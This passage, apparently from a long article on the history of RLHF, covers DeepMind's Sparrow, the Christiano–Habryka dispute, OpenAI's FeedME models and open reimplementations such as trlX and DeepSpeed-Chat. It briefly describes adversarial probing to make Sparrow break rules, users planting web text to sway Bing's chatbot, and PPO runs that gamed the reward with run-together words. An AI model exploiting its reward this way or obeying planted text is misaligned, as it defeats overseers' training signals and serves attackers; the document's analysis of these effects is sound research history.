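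To collect data on a rule, DeepMind's researchers asked a rater to try to get the model to break it, then judge whether the model had done so. They call this adversarial probing. Across the models tested during the project, raters recorded violations in 41 percent of ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or emotions and 9 percent for the rule against threats.

Anthropic had mostly let its workers decide what counted as harmful. Glaese and colleagues tested whether specific rules work better, using 1,078 conversations with the prompted model. In about half, raters tried to make it break one rule, and in the rest they tried to make it say anything harmful. Other raters then judged the conversations. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53 on whether the model had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had said something harmful in general.

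Specific rules also made better use of the data. The researchers trained one classifier to predict violations of each rule separately and another to predict only whether a conversation was unsafe. The first ranked a conversation with a violation above one without 85% of the time, and the second 77%. With half the training data, the first still did so 81% of the time. But the general instruction led raters to at least 19 conversations with harms that none of the rules covered.

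### Combining two kinds of reward

Sparrow uses separate reward models for preferences and rules. The preference model learned from about 50,000 new comparisons and 23,412 reused from GopherCite. Its training used the same kind of loss as OpenAI's GPT-2 experiments, with an irrelevant reply added to each comparison so that the model learns to score off-topic replies low.

The rule model reads a conversation followed by a question about whether Sparrow followed a given rule, and its score is the probability it assigns to "yes." Because the rule is part of the input, one model can score all 23 rules. The researchers collected 14,576 conversations through adversarial probing and trained the model on 70 percent of them, together with some ordinary conversations. They describe this approach as a version of instruction tuning, citing Google's FLAN paper.

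When a user writes a message, Sparrow drafts four replies without searching and four based on search results. It sends the one with the highest value of

$$R = \sigma(r - \bar{r})\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}.$$

Here $r$ is the reply's preference score, $\bar{r}$ is the average preference score, and $p_i$ is the probability that the reply follows rule $i$. The first factor uses the sigmoid function from the pairwise loss, and the second is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

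Suppose a reply scores one point above average on preference, almost certainly follows 22 of the 23 rules, and has a 10 percent chance of following the other. Its preference factor is 0.73 and its rule factor is 0.90, which multiply to 0.66. An average reply that certainly follows every rule gets 0.50. With this many rules, a well-liked reply can outscore an average one even though it very probably breaks a rule.

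Reinforcement learning combines the scores differently. The training program rescales the preference score and the average rule score so that they vary over a similar range, then adds them to automatic rewards for correct format and brevity. The algorithm is again A2C with a KL penalty. Glaese and colleagues also tried the V-MPO algorithm, but it needed more computation and was not significantly better.

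The prompts for this stage came from Reddit questions, truncated conversations with raters, and hostile questions generated by Chinchilla. Sparrow also played the user and replied to itself, producing new conversations of up to 12 messages to train on. As with Anthropic's generated prompts, this reduced the need for real users.

Training required holding five networks of Chinchilla's size in memory at once. OpenAI had reduced memory use with small reward models. DeepMind instead had all five networks share Chinchilla's lower layers, which it kept fixed, and gave each network its own upper layers.

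### Support and rule violations

The next table covers replies to factual questions. The first column of numbers shows the percentage of replies with evidence that raters found both plausible and supported by that evidence. The second shows how often a system gave evidence when raters thought it was needed.

| System | Plausible and supported | Evidence given when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted Chinchilla, always searches | 61 | 100 |
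| Prompted Chinchilla, chooses whether to search | 70 | 70 |
| Supervised model, chooses whether to search | 57 | 84 |
| Prompted Chinchilla, best-of-8 | 71 | 88 |
| Supervised model, best-of-8 | 76 | 91 |
| After reinforcement learning, best-of-2 | 68 | 87 |
| After reinforcement learning, best-of-8 (Sparrow) | 78 | 84 |

Sparrow's 78 percent is a clear improvement on the prompted model, but most of the improvement comes from choosing among eight replies. The supervised model scored only two points lower when its reply was also chosen from eight, and that difference is within the margin of error.

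Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8 percent of conversations in which people tried to make it do so. According to DeepMind's announcement, quoted in Praxis' *Safer Chatbot for Responsible AI*, the original dialogue model broke rules roughly three times as often. Training did not make Sparrow more resistant on the rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules, partly to spare raters distressing work, and searches often turned up web pages that seemed to support a forbidden answer.

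Training on preferences alone produced replies that people liked more but that broke the rules more often. Adding the rule scores reduced the violations, as did training on hostile conversations, and the combination worked best. Bai and colleagues had found a similar conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

The rules could not prevent a bias that appears only across many replies. On questions about social groups where the right answer was "I don't know", Sparrow gave that answer less often after reinforcement learning, and a measure of stereotyped answers rose from 0.05 to 0.10.

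### How close DeepMind came to the three-step method

| | InstructGPT | GopherCite | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Almost any written task | Single factual questions | Conversations seeking information |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Answers written by contractors | Model outputs that raters approved | Model outputs that raters preferred or that broke no rule |
| Reward models | One, with 6 billion parameters | One, with 7 billion | Separate models for preferences and rules, all based on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla |
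| Reinforcement learning | PPO with a KL penalty | A2C with a KL penalty | A2C with a KL penalty |
| Pretraining text mixed in | Yes | No | No |
| Replies drafted per request | One | Up to 64 | Eight |

Both DeepMind systems use the same order of training steps as InstructGPT. Neither uses PPO-ptx, and neither paper measures a broad alignment tax, so readers could not have learned from DeepMind's work how much performance a general model might lose on translation or reading tests.

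DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) announced Sparrow on 22 September, six and a half months after the InstructGPT preprint and nearly eight months after OpenAI's blog post. Glaese and colleagues had plenty of time to learn from both, and they cite Ouyang et al. and Stiennon et al. for their cycle of collecting judgments and retraining. We therefore can't tell from Sparrow's date when DeepMind would have built such a system without InstructGPT.

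Sparrow's sources are better evidence of its origins than its date. It took its reinforcement learning and part of its data from GopherCite. It also took its goals from Anthropic's 2021 paper, replacing "honest" with "correct", and its rules resemble LaMDA's safety objectives. In the GopherCite paper in March, Menick and colleagues had already described answering with quotations as a component for open-ended dialogue. DeepMind probably would have trained a conversational assistant anyway, though the publicity around InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant may have made the project more urgent.

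Outsiders would have learned less from an assistant like Sparrow than they did from InstructGPT. According to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, DeepMind considered Sparrow a proof of concept that was not ready for release. DeepMind published sample conversations, but it had no customers asking Sparrow to rewrite essays or draft emails, so it could not have provided evidence like OpenAI's about what such customers preferred.

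## 2022 and 2023: the dispute over whether others would have done it anyway

In January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano published a defense of his work on RLHF. He had led the 2017 experiments with video games and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Some people who feared powerful AI argued that this research had made language models profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made that criticism in response, and the two debated at length what would have happened without RLHF.

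Their dispute was mostly about the whole research program. Settling it would require knowing what would have happened if nobody at OpenAI had worked on RLHF from 2017 on. Other groups would have had no papers on Atari games or Reddit summaries to build on, and ChatGPT would have been different or would not have existed. Far less would have changed if OpenAI had done the same research but not published the InstructGPT paper and blog post in early 2022. Its engineers would still have known the method and could have built ChatGPT just as quickly, and everyone else could still have read the papers on summarization and WebGPT.

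Claims about how much ChatGPT changed the AI industry are therefore weak evidence about the effect of publishing InstructGPT, because publication could have affected the industry mainly by helping rivals catch up. But two parts of the dispute are relevant. If laboratories without OpenAI's former staff would not have used RLHF, they may have learned something from the paper that they would otherwise have missed. And if imitating good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, the paper's details about reward models and PPO were less useful to them.

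### Christiano's case

Christiano mainly argued that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later. Asking people which output is better, and training the model on their answers, is one of the simplest ways to get a model to do what people want, and companies that sell language models have an obvious reason to try it. He wrote that its development became "increasingly overdetermined" over time, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. He also expected safety research to account for only a small part of AI progress, because few people do it, they aren't trying to speed up progress, and many others are already looking for improvements in the same field.

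He kept to this view in later interviews. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he called RLHF "mostly a case of acceleration" and took little credit for predicting its importance because the method is so simple. He told TIME that other researchers, especially in robotics, had already worked on learning goals from people, though usually in much simpler settings.

His own history of the project fits this less well. He recalled that before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, and so did many people working on alignment. RLHF may have looked natural to him but not to the people who would have had to develop it in his place. If so, the 2017 paper, which showed how little human time the method needs, may have brought RLHF forward by more than he allowed. This argument doesn't extend to the InstructGPT paper, because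 by the time it came out, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic were all paying people to judge the output of large language models.

Christiano also argued that RLHF did not yet matter much to anyone's profits, because imitation learning worked nearly as well and companies could fix the most obvious problems with cruder methods. In a footnote added much later, he "wildly" guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. But that estimate includes his part in early language model training as well as RLHF, and it covers a period that ended before OpenAI did most of the work on InstructGPT.

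He thought that holding RLHF back would have delayed AI progress by less than RLHF's critics supposed. People would have underestimated what language models could do and invested less in them, but progress would have sped up once they noticed the models' abilities. On the podcast he guessed that if AI development slowed by a year in 2023, faster progress later would make up half or even two thirds of that year.

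If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano can take little credit for its benefits either. Habryka, who pressed him on a similar point, recalled earlier conversations in which people working on RLHF had said that the work might well not happen without them. They had also said that it would have little commercial effect, because otherwise profit-seeking laboratories would already be doing it. Habryka thought ChatGPT had refuted the second claim. He remembered Christiano making that claim too, but admitted that his memory might be wrong.

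Christiano replied that he had never expected RLHF not to happen. He had wanted it earlier, so that researchers could start on harder problems, and he had hoped that companies would adopt a clean and flexible method instead of a collection of hacks. He conceded that most of the research meant to build on RLHF had not worked well with GPT-3 and seemed to have begun working only with later models. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that work with smaller models. He considered this the best argument against the value of his work.

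### Habryka's reply

Habryka described RLHF as "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, which together amounted to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities. He attributed most of this to RLHF.

He also saw no sign that anyone else had been about to do the same. He wrote that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (it was closer to two and a half years), no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which he did not count because it had "in substantial parts the same employees".

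The long gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because few laboratories in 2020 had a language model large enough for RLHF to improve it as much as it improved GPT-3. DeepMind, for instance, announced Gopher only in December 2021, and GopherCite followed about three months later.

Christiano listed several other differences between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with the public, while the API was for developers, and had made it much easier for ordinary people to use. Most of them had not noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 had been, and they found out all at once. He expected that they would soon have found out anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He also thought that a ChatGPT trained only by supervised learning on good conversations would have had much the same effect.

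Christiano was clearly right on one point. ChatGPT came from a newer pretrained model, GPT-3.5, so RLHF was far from the only difference. Habryka's mistake was easy to make, because OpenAI had only started using the name GPT-3.5 publicly in late 2022. Some participants also compared ChatGPT with an older API model, text-davinci-002. One found the older model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT much better from the first day. Another thought the biggest change was how much of a conversation ChatGPT could take into account, and a third doubted that RLHF had anything to do with that.

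Habryka and Christiano disagreed mainly about the version of ChatGPT trained only on good conversations. Habryka thought it would have been much harder to build, because somebody would have had to write conversations that taught the model everything it should avoid, including the controversial remarks that had made earlier chatbots fail. Christiano answered that those chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker. He added that OpenAI had certainly used written demonstrations for InstructGPT, and that demonstrations give a company finer control over what a model learns. He thought their drawback was just that they produce a worse model.

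Another participant suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only modestly but prevent many bad ones. This seems plausible, and it would explain why researchers who compare average answers reach different conclusions from companies that worry about embarrassment.

### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

Christiano at first thought the $10 billion figure absurd. If ChatGPT had caused that much investment, he asked, how much had GPT-3 caused, or the transformer, or Microsoft's decision to fund OpenAI? He thought that if Habryka gave every cause that much credit, the effects would add up to a thousand times the variation they were supposed to explain.

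Habryka reasoned from a guess that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including what companies such as Google spent internally. He thought this total could easily vary by half from year to year, and that about half of the variation was due to the success or failure of products. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8 to 20 percent of that.

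Christiano had assumed a much narrower definition of investment. Under Habryka's, $10 billion meant an increase of only 2 to 5 percent, which he was happy to accept. He even corrected his own objection in Habryka's favor. When causes are independent, it is the squares of their effects that add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, there is room for a hundred separate causes worth $10 billion each, because

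$$100 \times 10^2 = 100^2.$$

They still disagreed about the effect of the money. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI closer by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into general AI and the race between Google and Microsoft to draw in more companies. Other participants doubted the inputs to these estimates. One calculated that four large companies investing $50 billion each in 2023 would each have had to hire about 55,000 people.

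Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, so by his figures the research program brought powerful AI at least four to eight weeks closer. Publishing the InstructGPT paper contributed to this speedup only if the paper also sped up OpenAI's rivals.

### Who had worked where

Habryka's case for leaving Anthropic out is strong. The people who developed RLHF for language models moved between the three laboratories that published on it, and some had started or managed the early projects:

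| Researcher | Part in the work | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Managed Christiano in 2017; co-wrote the papers on video games and Reddit summaries | Left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic |
| Geoffrey Irving | Started OpenAI's larger team on language models in 2018 | Left OpenAI for DeepMind |
| Paul Christiano | Took over the team from Irving; co-wrote InstructGPT | Left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center in early 2021 |
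| Amanda Askell | Co-wrote InstructGPT | Left OpenAI for Anthropic before the paper came out |
| Jan Leike | Co-wrote the 2017 paper at DeepMind; took over the team from Christiano | Left DeepMind for OpenAI |

Amodei influenced the research as well as managing it. In 2017, Christiano had considered using a program in place of the human judge, which would have been enough to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of judgments. Amodei persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. Amodei had therefore helped shape the method from the beginning, before Anthropic, the company he co-founded, built its RLHF assistant in 2022.

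Christiano told TIME that he left OpenAI around the time several of his collaborators left to found Anthropic. He said he left mainly to return to theory, but that their departure also gave him somewhat more reason to work with people outside OpenAI and less reason to talk to people inside it.

How much knowledge these people could take with them depends on when they left. Christiano considered the method of the 2020 summarization paper nearly ready for use in products, and some of the team began working on such uses before he left. Anyone who left around the start of 2021 would have known how to hire labelers, train a reward model and run PPO on a large language model, and might have known of the plan to apply these methods to the API. They could not have known the results from customers' prompts, which OpenAI had hardly begun to collect. The paper does not date Askell's departure, so she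 may have known more.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so its work is almost no help in judging whether RLHF would have existed without OpenAI's research program. But it is good evidence that the method had spread beyond OpenAI before the company published InstructGPT, which means OpenAI couldn't have kept the method to itself by withholding the paper.

However, knowledge that people carry with them reaches only the organizations that employ them. Anthropic and DeepMind could draw on years of OpenAI's experience, while a university or a start-up in another country would have had to rely on published papers. For such groups, Anthropic's early start matters mainly because Anthropic also published its work, including some of its data.

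DeepMind's GopherCite is a counterexample to Habryka's claim that no other laboratory had an RLHF pipeline, because the team had trained a model in all three stages by March 2022. But to change his mind, Habryka asked for examples from teams that were not "directly downstream" of Christiano's organizational involvement. GopherCite would probably not have satisfied Habryka, because Irving helped supervise it. The university groups that trained summarizers and translation systems on human ratings in 2018 and 2019 had no such ties to OpenAI, but they worked with much smaller models.

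Christiano offered a different example, John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after the success of GPT-3. Christiano was confident that Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without help. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman was partly motivated by safety. He guessed that Schulman would have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

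Schulman is a good example for Christiano's purpose because he was the lead author of the 2017 PPO paper, so it is easy to believe that he would have applied reinforcement learning to a language model. But he worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, so his case suggests that OpenAI would have developed RLHF without Christiano. It doesn't show what anyone outside OpenAI would have done without the InstructGPT paper.

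### What OpenAI's customers were using

Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF got some support from OpenAI's own products. In late 2022, the company put a list of its models on its website, the "model index for researchers", with a short description of how it had trained each one. The index and the earlier history of the API give this sequence for the largest models:

| Model on the API | Pretrained model | Further training |
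|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | Supervised, on demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Supervised, on demonstrations and top-rated outputs |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised, on demonstrations and top-rated outputs |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | PPO against a reward model |

OpenAI called its training method for 001 and 002 FeedME. The company counted an output as top-rated only if labelers had given it 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It used the same method for two smaller models, text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001.

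Readers of the January 2022 announcement had good reason to assume that the API's new default models had been trained with RLHF. OpenAI called RLHF its "core technique", wrote that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default on the API, and mentioned the difference in training only in a footnote. On the same day, Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported the results of the research and said that the model was now the API's default. In February, InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) described the new default model as a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned with RLHF.

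A LessWrong user later called this "a pretty definitive case of lying". Another replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, but that it had done little as an organization to clear up the confusion, and that individual researchers had done more. The first user then asked for one example of somebody who had avoided the mistake in the period between the announcement and the index. Since the footnote was accurate, "lying" seems too strong. But OpenAI had used the same name for the models in the paper and the models on sale, and it did not explain the difference for most of a year.

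OpenAI sold instruction-following models trained without PPO for the ten months between the announcement and the release of text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022. This is good evidence for Christiano's view that a company could sell such a model without reinforcement learning. It also means that much of what people believed in 2022 about the effects of RLHF came from using models trained by imitation.

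But FeedME involves much more than imitating human writing. Like RLHF, it needs people to rate the model's outputs, and it leaves out only the reward model and PPO. Asked which models had produced the top-rated outputs, Jan Leike said they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from plain pretrained ones. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some had been trained with PPO, then text-davinci-002 was trained partly to imitate RLHF models, and a company that had never used RLHF could not have made quite the same model.

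The imitation baseline in the InstructGPT paper, a supervised model, also benefited a little from human comparisons, because Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model's scores to choose its final version.

### How much PPO added

The most direct way to test Christiano's claim is to compare text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* does this on several tasks. Scale AI had supplied OpenAI with human feedback and was using the comparison to advertise its own software for evaluating language models, so it was not a neutral judge.

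The company first had both models classify 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four solved examples in the prompt, 002 got 91.6 percent right and 003 got 87.2 percent, a difference of only 11 reviews, which could be chance. Without examples, 003 was more than 30 percent more accurate than 002 and did about as well as 002 had with examples. Adding examples made 003 less accurate.

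Scale AI's workers also compared 100 explanations that the models gave for their classifications. They preferred 003's about 75 percent of the time, even though 002 had a solved example to follow and 003 had none. The new model was also much better at poetry. When asked for a short rhyming poem about winter in New York, 003 rhymed "cold" with "bold" and "grace" with "lace", while most of 002's lines did not rhyme. 003's lines also came closer to iambic pentameter, which 002's did not follow.

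When both models summarized the opening paragraphs of 60 Wikipedia articles, 003's summaries were about 65 percent longer than 002's. When limited to one sentence, 003 averaged 42 words and never used fewer than 32, while 002 averaged 23. Scale AI found the extra information useful in most cases but recommended 002 to anyone who valued brevity. The wordiness may well come from the training, since the reward model in OpenAI's summarization project also gave higher scores to longer summaries.

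Christiano said that other comparisons he had seen of the two models showed real but modest effects. The Yelp results could support both his view and Habryka's. A developer who puts solved examples in every prompt would have noticed little difference between 002 and 003. But members of the public, for whom ChatGPT was made, usually type only a request, and for them the difference could be large.

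The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from PPO. OpenAI warned in its index that models trained by the same method might have learned from different data, and it did not rule out other changes between 002 and 003. The InstructGPT paper's comparison with its own supervised model has a similar weakness. Both results suggest that the full method has a real advantage, but they don't measure how large it is over supervised training on the same human judgments.

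They also provide little information about a model's worst behavior, which Habryka considered the main commercial problem. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in the discussion that a small difference in accuracy on ordinary tasks may not help a company predict what will happen once thousands of hostile users try to make its chatbot misbehave.

Habryka thought he had found a test of this in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing. Some users soon published aggressive and bizarre replies from it. Branwen had guessed that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that a company needed RLHF to make a product it could sell. But Microsoft had not described how it trained the chatbot, so this was conjecture. Even if the guess was right, poor training data could have been to blame. One participant pointed out that the chatbot kept repeating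 itself, which neither text-davinci-002 nor Google's LaMDA had done, although both were trained without RLHF. The chatbot also read web pages, where users were planting text to influence it. Habryka granted that the data might be the problem but offered to bet that Microsoft would not match ChatGPT by supervised training alone.

In 2022, the confusion about the API models could have misled outsiders who wanted to copy OpenAI. A team that wanted a model like text-davinci-002 would naturally have turned to the InstructGPT paper and started work on PPO, the most resource-intensive and least reliable part of the method. Supervised training on demonstrations and top-rated answers would have brought it closer to text-davinci-002 with much less engineering. Outsiders learned that OpenAI was already selling a model trained this way only when OpenAI published its model index.

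## 2020 to 2026: what people who rebuilt the method relied on

Programmers outside OpenAI began rebuilding its human-feedback training in 2020, and larger teams followed in 2022 and 2023. Most name the procedure, code and data they used, so their work is evidence of which disclosures outsiders could use. It is weaker evidence of why they started, because the success of InstructGPT or ChatGPT may have persuaded a team to start even if its code and data came from elsewhere.

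### What outsiders could download

OpenAI released less with InstructGPT than with its earlier papers on human feedback:

| Work | Available to outsiders |
|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Training code for a smaller version of GPT-2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Filtered Reddit posts, comparisons of summaries, a 1.3-billion-parameter model and code for running it |
| Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | 19,578 comparisons of answers to questions |
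| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Sample outputs on public test tasks |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | About 118,000 helpfulness comparisons |

Anyone who wanted to repeat the InstructGPT training could take the settings from the paper, but had to find the code, the human judgments and a pretrained model elsewhere.

### TRL and the 2019 code

TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), the best-known software library for this kind of training, is older than InstructGPT. Leandro von Werra started it, and its public repository dates from 27 March 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects. That was six months after the GPT-2 experiments and 22 months before OpenAI explained InstructGPT on its blog.

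PyPI's *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)* describes version 0.0.1, which worked only with GPT-2. Its PPO program "largely follows the structure" of Ziegler and colleagues' program, and the page links to their paper and code. The user supplies a prompt, the model's response and a numerical reward. The program calculates a KL penalty with a second copy of GPT-2, subtracts it from the reward and updates the model. A single network generates the text and predicts the reward, as in the 2019 experiments.

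This early version covered only the last of InstructGPT's three steps. In its main example, GPT-2 learns to write positive film reviews using rewards from a sentiment classifier, so people didn't have to compare outputs. But it made a working PPO trainer for language models publicly available long before the InstructGPT paper appeared.

### trlX and the plan for an open InstructGPT

CarperAI, a lab within the open research collective EleutherAI, explicitly modeled its work on InstructGPT. The Decoder reported that CarperAI and partners including Scale AI and Hugging Face planned to release a large open model trained to follow instructions. The team called this the Instruct-GPT project and developed a library named trlX for the training. According to Ecosyste.ms, trlX began as a copy of TRL, so its code also goes back to the 2019 experiments.

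CarperAI's researchers and their collaborators needed human comparisons to test the library, but OpenAI had published none from InstructGPT. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) therefore repeated the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and the helpfulness training of Bai and colleagues. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a walkthrough of the summarization work, uses the Reddit posts and comparisons from OpenAI's download page. The files have 92,858 comparisons for training alone, well above the 64,832 in the 2020 paper.

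Havrilla and colleagues trained models with up to 20 billion parameters. For summaries, human judges preferred the PPO-trained models to supervised models of the same size more than 70 percent of the time at the two largest sizes. For the assistant, they preferred the PPO-trained models at least 60 percent of the time at every size, down to 160 million parameters. So a team outside the large laboratories could get clear benefits from RLHF with public comparisons and freely downloadable pretrained models.

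To save memory, the team also kept the models' lower layers fixed and shared, as DeepMind's Sparrow had done. With all but two layers fixed, the larger models needed almost 50 percent less memory. About 200,000 prompts for the assistant came from Anthropic's data and from conversations that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had generated. The team borrowed less from InstructGPT, whose definitions of correct and harmful answers it adapted for its own judges.

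Havrilla and colleagues also looked into a question that OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers had left open. OpenAI had found an alignment tax, while Anthropic's large models kept their abilities, and Anthropic had not begun with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. To test whether this step causes the losses, the researchers ran PPO both with and without it. These are the scores, in percent, of a model with 6.9 billion parameters:

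| Test | Pretrained model | Supervised only | Supervised, then PPO | PPO only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 15.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 14.9 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 56.4 | 39.8 | 40.9 | 60.5 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 48.8 | 43.2 | 42.1 | 49.5 |

The researchers conclude that the tax comes mainly from supervised fine-tuning. That fits their own models, although the 20-billion-parameter model also lost ten points on LAMBADA with PPO alone. Some of OpenAI's results conflict with it, since GPT-3 lost far more on reading questions during PPO than during the supervised step. The trlX models were also fine-tuned on the preferred answers in Anthropic's comparisons, which other models had written, and better demonstrations might have done less damage. Only the two largest models could skip supervised fine-tuning, because the smaller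 ones could not learn from the reward without it.

### DeepSpeed-Chat and the cost of PPO

After ChatGPT, more teams wanted to copy the full procedure, and many named InstructGPT as the source. Microsoft's DeepSpeed group, which makes software for training large models, followed InstructGPT the most literally. The group announced DeepSpeed-Chat in April (DeepSpeed, 2023). In *DeepSpeed-Chat*, Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) promise a "one-to-one correspondence" with InstructGPT's three steps.

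Yao and colleagues also included two features that they say other projects often left out. The first mixes pretraining text into PPO, as in PPO-ptx. The second keeps a running average of the model's parameters during training, with more weight on recent values. They cite the InstructGPT paper for the finding that this average usually gives better answers than the parameters from the final update.

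Microsoft wrote its own code and started from Meta's publicly available OPT models. In the standard example, a 13-billion-parameter language model is trained against a 350-million-parameter reward model, a larger size ratio than OpenAI's. On eight GPUs, the supervised step took 2.5 hours, reward model training 15 minutes and PPO 10.8 hours.

PPO is slow partly because the model writes its answers one token at a time. In this setup, writing was only about 20 percent of the computation but could take most of the time. The DeepSpeed program therefore switches between one arrangement of the model for writing and another for updating it. Yao and colleagues estimated that the PPO step for a model as large as GPT-3 would take 20 hours on 64 GPUs and cost $5,120 at Microsoft's prices.

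These figures leave out the cost of human data. DeepSpeed-Chat can combine several datasets and divide them among the three steps, but someone has to supply them. The paper illustrates the quality of its model with a short conversation in which the model explains Microsoft to a six-year-old. This is much weaker evidence of quality than OpenAI's comparisons on customers' prompts, so the project is much better evidence that outsiders could repeat the procedure than that they could match the results.

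### OpenAssistant's volunteers

In *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues write that Ouyang and colleagues "proposed a three stage procedure", and complain that the human feedback it needs is expensive and often stays private. For OpenAssistant, more than 13,500 volunteers used a website to produce a public replacement, with 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings.

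The volunteers built the conversations as trees. One person wrote an opening request, several others each wrote a reply as the assistant, and further volunteers ranked these replies. The conversation could then continue from any reply. Each tree supplied demonstrations for the supervised step and rankings for the reward model. People wrote about 95 percent of the messages, so the rankings mostly compare human answers, whereas InstructGPT's labelers ranked model outputs. A reward model trained on these rankings may be worse at detecting mistakes that only a language model would make.

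Points and leaderboards encouraged people to contribute, and a separate "Trollboard" helped moderators find users whose messages attracted complaints. Contributors wrote so many opening requests that the project used a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversation trees, 10,968 were complete and 52,159 were single requests still waiting in the lottery. A small number of very active users wrote a large share of the messages.

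The project collected 69,614 assistant messages, while OpenAI had demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. This shows that an outside group could obtain requests and answers without having customers, although volunteers interested in AI may ask for different things than customers do. The project had to organize thousands of people to do this, which gives some idea of how hard it was to replace the data OpenAI had kept back.

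### Whose procedure, code and data

| Project | Procedure | Code | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, version 0.0.1 | Ziegler and colleagues, PPO only | Follows the 2019 code | None needed for its main example |
| trlX | Stiennon and colleagues; Bai and colleagues | Began as a copy of TRL | OpenAI's summary comparisons; Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | Ouyang and colleagues | Microsoft's own | A mixture of datasets |
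| OpenAssistant | Ouyang and colleagues | Its own website for collecting data | Its own volunteers |

The procedure column overstates how much these projects depended on InstructGPT. Havrilla and colleagues credit the three stages to Stiennon and colleagues, while Kilcher and colleagues credit them to the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues. Researchers tend to cite the best-known account of a method, and by 2023 that was the InstructGPT paper. Without it, OpenAssistant could have followed the paper by Bai and colleagues, which had been public for a year and also covered a general assistant.

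DeepSpeed-Chat depended more on InstructGPT because it adopted PPO-ptx. But that feature was optional, and Microsoft could have built the rest from the paper on summarizing Reddit posts.

### Why Huang and colleagues went back to 2020

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), from Hugging Face, the Mila institute in Montreal and the Chinese company NetEase, set out to rebuild OpenAI's 2020 summarization project and measure the result carefully. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, they give three reasons why the InstructGPT method had been hard to reproduce. Small choices in the program can make training fail, answers to general instructions are hard to evaluate (they mention checking 800 lines of generated code), and each experiment takes a long time. Summaries are short, which makes both judging and training faster.

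"The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO" trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia family, running the whole process four times at each size with different random starting values. It used a single learning rate (the size of each adjustment) throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good one for each step. GPT-3.5 then compared the models' summaries of Reddit posts with those the posters had written.

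The larger models did better at every step, as OpenAI had reported. The best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80 percent of the comparisons judged by GPT-3.5. The two larger sizes also did better than OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. Part of the PPO models' advantage over supervised models came from summary length, but they still won when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length. These win rates aren't directly comparable to OpenAI's, which came from human labelers.

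Two of the four PPO runs with the smallest model earned a higher total reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time. The models in these two runs had started to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Stiennon and colleagues had described this over-optimization, and here it appeared with ordinary settings.

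### Details that only the code made clear

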